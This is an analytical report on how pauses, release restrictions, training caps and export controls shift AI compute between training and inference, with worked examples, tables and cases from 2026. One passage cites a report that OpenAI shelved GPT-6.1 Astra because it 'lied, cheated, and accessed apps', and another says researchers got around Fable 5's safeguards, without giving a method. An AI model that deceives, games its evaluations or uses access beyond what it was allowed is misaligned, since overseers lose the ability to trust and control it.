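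Training can also shift abroad without any developer relocating, if foreign rivals continue while American companies stop. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland argues from the same short lead that the United States should pause early and use the time to negotiate with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. American developers would then need much of their training compute again, perhaps at short notice, so they have a reason to keep their chips during a pause.

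## What limits on release do to the split

A release restriction stops a developer from selling a model it has already trained, or limits which customers it can sell to. This immediately cuts customer inference on the new model. It can also reduce training, because developers rely on a model's revenue to cover the cost of training it, and they have less reason to train the next one if they expect to sell it late or to few customers. Total compute may therefore shrink while the split between training and inference hardly changes.

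### A model that earns for twelve months

Suppose a model costs $800 million to develop and brings in $100 million a month after the cost of serving it. It sells for 12 months, until a better model replaces it, and the developer makes a profit of $400 million. If a rule forces this developer to wait three months before release but leaves its rivals free to release, the better model still arrives on the original date, which leaves nine months of sales. The developer loses a quarter of the income and three quarters of the profit. The most it could spend on development without making a loss falls from $1.2 billion to $900 million.

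The loss is larger if a model earns most when it is new. If monthly income falls in a straight line from its peak to zero over the 12 months, missing the first three months costs

1 − (9/12)² ≈ 44 percent

of the total.

If every developer has to wait three months, the better model is also three months late. The first model still earns for 12 months, but its developer receives the income three months later. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, that delay reduces its value by about 2.4 percent. The developer also keeps selling its previous model in the meantime, since no rival has released a replacement.

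A national rule falls between these cases. If foreign developers not bound by the rule compete for 30 percent of the model's income, the loss is roughly 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 2.4, or 9 percent.

Twelve months is a long life for a model in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, added GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The shorter a model's life, the more a fixed wait hurts its developer when rivals do not have to wait. The 30-day wait in the table is the longest review that a White House framework would allow before wider release, according to Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

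| Wait | Income lost if the model lasts 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 percent | 16 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 months | 25 percent | 50 percent | 100 percent |

These figures overstate the loss if a model goes on earning after a better one appears, as many do.

The effect on the split depends on whether the developer expected the restriction. A developer might plan to use 50 units of compute for training and 50 for inference over the model's life. If the rule arrives after training has ended and removes a quarter of the inference, training's share rises to 57 percent and total compute falls from 100 units to 87.5. If the developer expected the rule and cut training by a quarter too, the split stays even and total compute falls to 75 units.

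### The release restrictions of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI held back models several times in 2026. Three of the four main cases were company decisions, and one followed a legal order.

| Restriction | Who decided | Period | What other customers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only | Anthropic | From April | Claude Opus models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone | 12 June to 1 July | All other Claude models |
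| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | October release cancelled | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Announced in November, until misuse filters improve | Models already on sale |

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. About two months later, on 9 June, it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

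The legal order came three days after that launch. The government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects developers to consider whether they need such checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). With these checks, a similar order would remove less customer inference.

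Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved an unreleased model, and gave safety as the reason. Gangwar adds that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Agents that work alone can run for hours, so OpenAI probably gave up some growth in inference as well as sales.

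Neither company has published how any of these restrictions affected usage or revenue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figures. Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 75% between the second quarter and the third, so a 19-day suspension did not stop that spending from growing. This is weak evidence about customers, because the total includes research and much of it may already have been under contract.

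Anthropic's terms for relaunching Fable 5 hint that demand for its chips was high. Most subscribers could use the model for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. A company with idle chips would have little reason to ration a model this way. Anthropic was already short of capacity in April. A developer whose chips are full can hold back a model without losing much inference, because other customers' requests will use the freed capacity.

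Restricted release can also lead to heavy use by a few organisations. According to Epoch AI, notable organisations disclosed about 1,550 serious software flaws in June and 2,500 in July, roughly three and five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners probably contributed to the increase, but Fable 5 and other strong models were also available for part of that time. The counts also don't measure how much compute was used to find the flaws.

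### Users who stay on older models or leave

When a new model is unavailable, most existing customers can keep using the one they had. Anthropic kept all its other models running during the June suspension, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A day after the order, Willison could not use Fable 5, so he gave a database problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which found several promising solutions. Similarly, if a classifier, a small model that checks for misuse, blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, so the inference stays with Anthropic.

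How much compute this preserves depends on how many tasks the developer keeps and how much compute the older model needs for each:

inference kept = share of tasks kept × (compute per task on the old model ÷ compute per task on the new one)

If the older model needs three times as much compute per task, the developer can lose two thirds of the tasks and still use the same number of chips. Anthropic's finance chief has said that a new generation is normally three times cheaper to serve, so that ratio is plausible for models in the same class. Fable 5 is different because it belongs to the Mythos class, which Anthropic placed above Opus, as AI Central's *Grounded* explains, and a larger model generally needs more compute for each token. If Opus 4.8 used half as much compute per task as Fable 5, moving Fable 5's tasks to it would have halved the compute used for them, even if no customer left.

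Customers may also move to another developer. In April, Axios reported that OpenAI said it would double its usage limits after Anthropic capped use during peak hours. A rival with spare capacity could respond to a release restriction in the same way. The requests would then run on the rival's chips, and the industry's total inference may barely change.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers still more choice. When Anthropic examined Amazon's report, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack in the report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 added little danger, and the test covered routine security work. Customers cut off from Fable 5 still had several alternatives for such work,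 but those who needed the abilities unique to Mythos had no substitute.

A rule that covers only the largest American developers would therefore move some inference to chips those developers do not control. Epoch AI attributes a large share of the world's AI compute to other users, and some of the substitute models could run on it. Nobody has measured how many customers switched during the June suspension. It lasted nineteen days, which was long enough for a programmer to pick another model from a menu but probably too short for a large company to rebuild its software around one.

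### Internal inference on an unreleased model

A developer can still use a model that it isn't allowed to sell. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and the still unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. OpenAI also used a more capable unreleased model in the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

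Internal use is growing with or without release restrictions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Much of the extra code may matter little for research, but writing it with Claude takes inference, and testing it takes further compute.

Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has a strong incentive to increase its development compute in proportion. His formula for software progress, in which research labour and development compute multiply each other, shows why. The progress gained from one more unit of compute is proportional to

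(labour ÷ compute)^0.55

If a new model doubles the effective amount of research labour, an extra chip for experiments becomes 46 percent more valuable, and it stays more valuable until the developer has also doubled its compute for experiments. Holding a model back from customers while using it for research could therefore shift chips towards development, and the developer still gets part of the return on training the model.

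Internal use brings in no revenue, however, so a developer that stops selling new models must fund this research from older models or from investors. Competition makes that harder. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in mid-2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would only change who leads. Its later pause on general releases was unilateral, but the company could still train models and use them internally. A waiting period on research use would weaken this offset.

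### Safety testing and monitoring

Developers that delay a release for safety reasons normally spend some of that time testing. Anthropic has also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The company has published one estimate of how much compute safety work takes.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, put safety research at about 6 percent of the company's development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July. It also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news reports disagree on what it measures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a detailed Chinese account published on 18 September, the 12 percent is safety work's share of the research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety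 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all development compute used for AI-driven research.

Under EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research took about an eighth of development compute, while under the Chinese report's reading it could have taken up to half. Half is the maximum because 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 percent that went to safety altogether. The Chinese reading seems more likely, since that report goes through the measurements in detail, and it also states that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

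If 60 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was used for development, the 6 percent of that for safety research comes to about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4 percent of the whole fleet. If a release restriction cut customer inference by a tenth, Anthropic would have to more than double its safety research to use the freed chips. The AI Futures Project wants developers to devote 25 percent of all their compute to safety, roughly seven times Anthropic's share on these assumptions.

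The 6 percent is a conservative estimate because, according to IT之家, Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers. The company also said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Claude agents that worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, which Anthropic's end-2025 fleet could supply in less than half a minute at $2 per chip-hour.

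Monitoring may use more compute than such research, because it grows with the number of requests. Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Its later checks flag around 100,000 conversations a week for a closer look. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, about one unit of compute is set aside for misuse checks for every five that serve customers. But much of this monitoring happens when customers use a model, so a rule that keeps them from using it also removes the need for that monitoring. Testing before release adds compute during a delay, while classifiers add it mainly after the model goes on sale.

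### Whether demand follows capability or price

How long older models can keep the chips in use depends on why customers use more AI each year. If they mainly want new abilities, demand will level off when releases stop, but if they mainly respond to lower prices, a developer can keep demand growing by making its existing models cheaper.

Some evidence suggests that people give models more valuable work as the models improve. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and compared the tasks with freelance job postings. The value of a typical task rose by about 25 percent over that period, in almost every kind of work, though users may also have learned to use the tool better. The share of GitHub software projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled over roughly the same period, which could be because the agents improved or because more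 programmers heard about them.

Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman found in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance had also fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, compared with 5- to 10-fold in the earlier estimates. Axios reports that total spending keeps rising because usage has grown faster than compute costs have fallen. It compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it.

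But rising spending does not prove that cheaper AI caused the growth. Let e be the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by a small 1 percent. With a 13-fold price fall,

growth in spending = growth in demand at unchanged prices × 13^(e − 1)

On the earlier figures, OpenAI's spending on inference grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. If that spending tracks what customers pay and their prices fell 13-fold, the growth is compatible with different values of e. If lower prices explain all the growth, e is about 1.6. If e is 1, lower prices leave spending unchanged, and new users and abilities must account for all the growth. If e is 0.5, demand at unchanged prices must have grown about 16-fold. Free users make e harder to estimate because they respond to usage limits instead of prices.

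The June suspension, when Anthropic withdrew its most capable public model for 19 days but kept selling its others, could help separate these explanations. Daily token counts for each model would show how many tasks moved to Opus and how many left Anthropic's models altogether, although three days of sales before the suspension give a poor baseline. Anthropic has not published those counts.

New models bring much of the decline in prices, so a long ban on releases would slow that decline as well as the arrival of new abilities. Developers could still cut prices by accepting lower profits on their existing models.

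Suppose a release restriction reduces demand for a developer's models by a quarter at current prices. The table shows how far the developer would have to cut prices to bring use back to its old level.

| Price elasticity | Price cut needed | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 percent | 56 percent |
| 1 | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| 1.6 | 16 percent | 84 percent |

In every row, customer inference returns to its former level and the chips are as busy as before, but the developer earns less per chip. The problem would get larger as computing capacity grows. An analysis published by Epoch AI in October 2026 suggests that the AI compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. To fill that capacity with existing models, developers would have to find much more work for them, and customers might pay for much of it only at a lower price.

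## Whether chips and data centres can move between training and inference

Customers can use compute released from training only if the chips and buildings suit inference. Most AI chips in use can both train models and run them, but the two uses depend on different parts of the hardware. Recent chips have improved much more at running agents than at arithmetic, so an older chip released from training may add far less inference capacity than its H100-equivalent rating suggests.

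### Why training needs fast networks

In pretraining, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The groups then combine their corrections to the model before starting the next batch. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10,000 H100s. Each copy is spread over 64 chips, and each batch contains 16 million tokens. At 40 percent utilisation, the arithmetic for one batch takes about 2.4 seconds. Each chip must also send about 6 gigabytes of corrections, which takes about 0.12 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, a typical speed between servers in a training cluster.

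On links a tenth as fast, the exchange would take 1.25 seconds, and the chips would spend a third of their time waiting unless software overlapped the exchange with the arithmetic. One failed chip can also stop the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy.

Running a model takes much less memory and communication between chips than training it. At 8-bit precision, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with room to spare. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could run 5,000 separate copies, and no pair of chips would have to exchange data with another pair. A training cluster can therefore serve users without any change to its network, but a collection of inference servers may need a new network before it can train a large model.

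### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time.

To write a token, the chips must fetch every active parameter from memory. At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes one byte and requires two operations. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with a single user its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, therefore limits the speed. Two H100s need 15 milliseconds to fetch 100 gigabytes of active parameters, which limits one user to about 67 tokens per second unless the service uses shortcuts such as having a small model guess several tokens ahead.

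Prefill makes much better use of the arithmetic units. With a 1,000-token prompt, each byte fetched from memory is used in 2,000 operations, more than the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch that byte.

A service can make decode more efficient by serving many users at once, because each fetch of the parameters then produces a token for every user. At about 300 simultaneous requests, an H100 would spend as long on arithmetic as on fetching the parameters. But each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, which the chips must store and reread for every new token. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a 100,000-token session needs about 33 gigabytes of cache, two fifths of an H100's memory. Long coding sessions therefore fill the memory well before the chip has enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

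Serving more users at once uses chips more fully, but it also makes each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it generated only 804 per second in total, but 161 for each user.

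A chip moved from pretraining to inference would complete about half as many operations per second, judging by the midpoints of the utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Some services reduce the loss by running prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (generating the answer) on separate chips. This split would also let a developer use older chips with fast arithmetic but less memory for prefill, and newer ones for decode.

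### Why older chips are worth less for agents

Counting H100-equivalents measures arithmetic, so it misses most of the improvement in decode. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li of Epoch AI introduces an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for agent work but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic, and that when 72 of these chips share one fast connection, each has about 1.9 times the capacity of a similar chip in a group of eight.

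These figures are modelled, but a test points the same way. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. This is the vendor's best case, for one model and one speed target. The advantage would probably be smaller for short chats, which need little cache.

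The 15 percent cap on development would have released about 610,000 H100-equivalents of compute at OpenAI. If all of the released chips were GB300s, there would be 244,000 of them. If they were all older H100s, they could run only as much agent inference as about 24,000 GB300s, or about a tenth as much.

Older chips keep more of their value in training than in inference. An H100 does 40 percent as much arithmetic as a GB300 but only 4 percent as much agent work. If a rule stopped training, owners of H100s would lose the use in which their chips compete best, and rents for those chips could fall sharply even while developers kept buying new ones for inference. If a rule limited training without banning it, a developer would do better to train on its old chips and serve agents on its new ones.

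The difference shows up in world totals. In November 2026 Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales to produce the growth rates given earlier, 4.6-fold in a year for agent-style inference and 2.6-fold for arithmetic. If no chips retired, the capacity added during the year delivered about 2.25 times as much agent inference per operation as the existing stock, because

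(4.6 − 1) ÷ (2.6 − 1) = 2.25

Faster memory is probably a large part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

These growth rates depend on the type of work the chips do. Epoch AI separately estimated that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. Forecasting whether customers could use all the chips freed by a limit on training therefore requires assumptions about both how many customers there are and what they will ask for.

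### Chips built mainly for inference

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that no single design suits agent inference, because the amount of arithmetic needed for each byte of memory varies greatly between tasks and models. One of its examples is Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts. It can do a lot of arithmetic but uses cheaper, slower memory than Nvidia's main chips.

Groq designed its chips for fast decode. They keep the model in on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but holds only about 230 megabytes per chip, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision needs more than 300 chips. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Nvidia absorbed Groq's team in a $20 billion deal. Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, now has a large inference customer in OpenAI, though its chips can also train models. TMTPost's *Edge AI Daily 早报（12月2日）* reports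 that by December 2026 Nvidia was working with Cerebras on inference systems that combine different kinds of chips.

Cheaper general-purpose chips can also handle inference well when the model is small enough. Nexithon Technologies cites figures from Amazon's cloud business that compare several Nvidia chips with the small L4. The L40S, which lacks the fast links used for large training runs, has about 2.5 times the L4's throughput at 1.7 times the cost, while the H100 has 3.5 times the throughput at 3 times the cost. For a mid-sized model, a customer who buys H100s pays for features that inference doesn't use.

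Google's TPUs can handle both training and inference. Google trains its Gemini models on them and now sells them to outside customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested the seventh generation in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) and found up to 50 percent better inference performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) explains that the test used one model and single questions, while many TPU customers wanted results for long agent sessions. The test also compared the TPU with Nvidia's individual chips rather than its 72-chip racks, which would be stronger competition.

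The case for buying specialised chips depends on how long a developer expects a rule to last. If it expects a pause to end within a year, it has good reason to pay more for chips that can return to training. A cap that seemed permanent would make inference-only designs more attractive, but a developer that had bought Groq-style chips could not use them for training if the government later lifted the cap.

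### Which suppliers gain or lose

A shift towards inference changes what developers buy around the processor as well as the processor itself.

| Supplier of | Likely effect of a shift to inference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Gain per chip | Decode speed and long sessions depend on it |
| Storage | Gain | Services save old sessions instead of recomputing them |
| Links within a rack | Gain | Larger groups of chips can share one model |
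| Networks across a campus | Loss | Separate copies of a model exchange little data |
| Ordinary processors | Gain if agents grow | Agents run software between calls to the model |
| Nvidia's chips | Mixed | Its racks are strong at inference, but so are several rivals |

Memory makers have the clearest reason to prefer inference, even though their shares fell after the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. That reason applies per chip sold, so memory sales can still fall if a rule shifts compute towards inference but cuts the total number of chips.

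Storage can replace some computing. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on an eight-chip server. When the server used only the chips' memory, 60 percent of its prefill work was reprocessing earlier material. With a shared storage system for old sessions, it generated 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour, according to Nexithon Technologies. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the mechanism is sound because agents send the same long history back to the model at every step.

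Network suppliers would keep some sales because, as SemiAnalysis points out, agent services have to move caches quickly between servers and send each request to the server that holds its history. But each transfer involves fewer chips than a training run, so a service needs less of the expensive equipment that connects a whole campus at full speed.

Agents also run tests, search files and use other software, which they do on ordinary processors. According to Quartz (2026), the chipmaker AMD expects the ratio to move from one processor for every four or eight AI chips towards one for one. AMD sells these processors and doubled its forecast for the market in less than six months, so its ratio may be somewhat high. Internal research agents need ordinary processors too, so a rule against using agents for AI research would reduce demand for them.

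Nvidia's position is harder to judge. Its software and the many engineers trained on it have protected its sales, most strongly in training, where researchers constantly try new methods. A finished model runs the same calculations billions of times, so adapting it to another chip is worth the effort. Anthropic already runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, Peake reports. The computing capacity of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the quarter to autumn 2026, Epoch AI estimates. Google and Amazon would probably gain market share if training shrank.

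### Remote campuses and sites near users

Training campuses are often far from large cities, while internet companies have traditionally kept services closer to users to shorten the wait. Distance matters less for language models because they take much longer to start responding than the signal takes to travel. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a user 2,000 kilometres away waits 20 milliseconds for the round trip. In the MLCommons test, the slowest tenth of requests waited about 200 milliseconds or more for the first token even when the system had only five requests to handle. With 1,536 requests, the slowest tenth waited over nine seconds.

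If an agent calls software on the customer's own computers 200 times, network travel adds only four seconds to a job that may last an hour. Text also needs little network capacity. A campus that writes 10 million tokens per second sends about 40 megabytes per second before overheads, less than many homes can receive. Voice conversations and robots are more sensitive to delay, and video needs far more capacity. Some customers also need their data to stay in a particular country, so they can't use a campus outside it.

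Training and inference differ more in how reliable their power supply must be. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so its owner may spend less on backup generators. An inference service can't serve customers at a site that has lost power. Suppose adding generators to a 100-megawatt campus that has none costs $1 million per megawatt, or $100 million. At 1,450 watts per chip, the campus can run about 69,000 H100s, worth around $2.1 billion at $30,000 each, so the generators would cost about 5 percent as much as the chips. Both prices are assumptions, but even if the generators cost twice as much, adding them would be cheaper than leaving the chips unused. A developer with several campuses could skip the generators and send requests to another site during an outage.

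Power equipment built for training also works well for inference. The chips in a training run switch between computing and waiting for data at the same time, which can make a campus's power demand jump by many megawatts within seconds. A site that can handle those jumps can also handle an inference service, whose power demand changes more gradually over the day.

Moving from inference to training is harder than the reverse. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while many older data centres cool their servers with air and supply a small fraction of that power to each rack. The owner would have to install new pipes, pumps and electrical equipment, and the local grid might not have enough power. These older sites are near users, but they cannot hold the racks that serve agents best. A new training campus may therefore suit agent inference better than a building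 designed for online services.

The sites most at risk combine several weaknesses, such as a remote campus full of H100s in groups of eight, with a power contract that lets the utility cut supply at busy times. Such a campus could still train models but would serve demanding customers poorly. Its owner could replace the chips and keep the building, grid connection and cooling, though older halls might need the same upgrades as an urban site. A half-finished building is easier to adapt because the owner can still change the planned servers and backup power.

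### Export controls and the H20

US export controls are the best historical test of a rule that affects training and inference differently. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main measure in these controls is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

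The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. The slower links should have hurt training more than inference, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, partly by organising the work so that the chips exchanged less data.

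In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on links. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some slower chips with high performance for their area. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | TPP | 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Memory, gigabytes | Links, gigabytes per second |
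|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 900 |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19 percent more memory bandwidth. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.9 million chip-days on H100s and about 19 million on H20s. DeepSeek's two-month training run would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s.

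The H20 was often the better chip for writing answers. Two H20s can read the 100-gigabyte model from memory in 12.5 milliseconds and give a single user up to 80 tokens per second, compared with 67 on two H100s. If caches are small, the H20 stays ahead until each copy of the model handles about 44 requests at once, when its slower arithmetic becomes the limit. Long sessions extend its advantage, because rereading their caches depends on memory bandwidth. But prefill, the stage that reads the prompt, takes nearly seven times as long on an H20 as on an H100.

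The H20 could also help with one part of training. A Chinese developer could generate rollouts for reinforcement learning on H20s and use its scarce H100s or H800s to update the model. The rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance, which by 2025 no longer cleanly separated training from inference. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, predicted that Washington would extend the ban to weaker chips like the H20.

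In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with comparable memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The charge would have been about $1 billion higher, but Nvidia found another use for some of the materials. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. In the following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, so the chips still had some value in other markets.

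### From the H20 to the rules of late 2026

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months before the US government let sales resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 Washington went further and agreed to consider licences for the H200, which is good at both training and inference. Washington's new limits were a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second. It was no longer trying to allow inference while holding back training.

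*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences for H200s but almost none had been delivered. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Together, those chips had about a third of the arithmetic capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

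A rule on remote access followed on 19 November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the export controls, presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting computing capacity abroad that they can't import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

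The threshold applies to arithmetic capacity whether the customer trains a model or runs one, although the rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems. Like the older limits, it excludes memory. A data centre with GB300s could therefore provide Chinese customers with several times as much inference for AI agents as one with H100s before reaching the threshold.

Data centres in Malaysia or Singapore that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Some may have to find other customers, which shows that a rule can strand a data centre for reasons unrelated to its hardware. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress replied that a backlog of orders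 for newer chips would protect the company's total revenue. Both could be right if other customers buy the chips that would have met Chinese demand.

### How far the case applies to limits on training

Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip that is poor at training. Those sales are evidence of demand for inference hardware, but the companies could not legally import anything better at the time, and some wanted the H20 for training rollouts. They also still had other ways to train. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. H20 sales therefore don't show how much inference hardware a developer would buy if it had to stop training.

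The controls also applied to only one part of the world, while buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. When Washington blocked a sale, Nvidia could use most of its production capacity for other buyers, and it lost money mainly on the H20s it had already made or ordered. A limit on every large developer would leave no comparable group of buyers to take the surplus. Nvidia's charge is therefore a poor guide to the total loss under such a limit, though it does show how quickly a rule can make specialised stock hard to sell.

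The case is more useful for predicting how chipmakers respond. Twice, Nvidia responded to a new limit within months by modifying an existing design to fit just under it, and each time it kept the capabilities the rule did not measure. A cap on the speed of chip clusters, like those in the treaty proposals, would create the same incentive. Under a limit of 10^20 8-bit operations per second, a developer could install about 50,000 H100s or 338,000 H20s. The H20s would have eight times as much memory bandwidth in total, so a rule meant to limit computing could increase orders for both chips and memory.

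## How compute demand becomes chip orders and construction

Owners have already paid for any chips that a rule frees from training. Their spending on chips and buildings changes only when they decide how much more to buy or build, which depends on the gap between the capacity they want and the capacity they have.

### Why orders fall further than demand

Purchases in any year make up that gap:

purchases = capacity wanted at the end of the year − capacity surviving from last year

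Suppose buyers have 100 units of capacity, 20 wear out during the year, and they want 200 by the end of it. They have 80 left, so they have to buy 120. If they want fewer than 200, the whole reduction comes out of the 120.

| Capacity wanted | Fall in capacity wanted | Purchases needed | Fall in purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 120 | None |
| 195 | 2.5 percent | 115 | 4 percent |
| 180 | 10 percent | 100 | 17 percent |
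| 150 | 25 percent | 70 | 42 percent |
| 80 | 60 percent | 0 | 100 percent |

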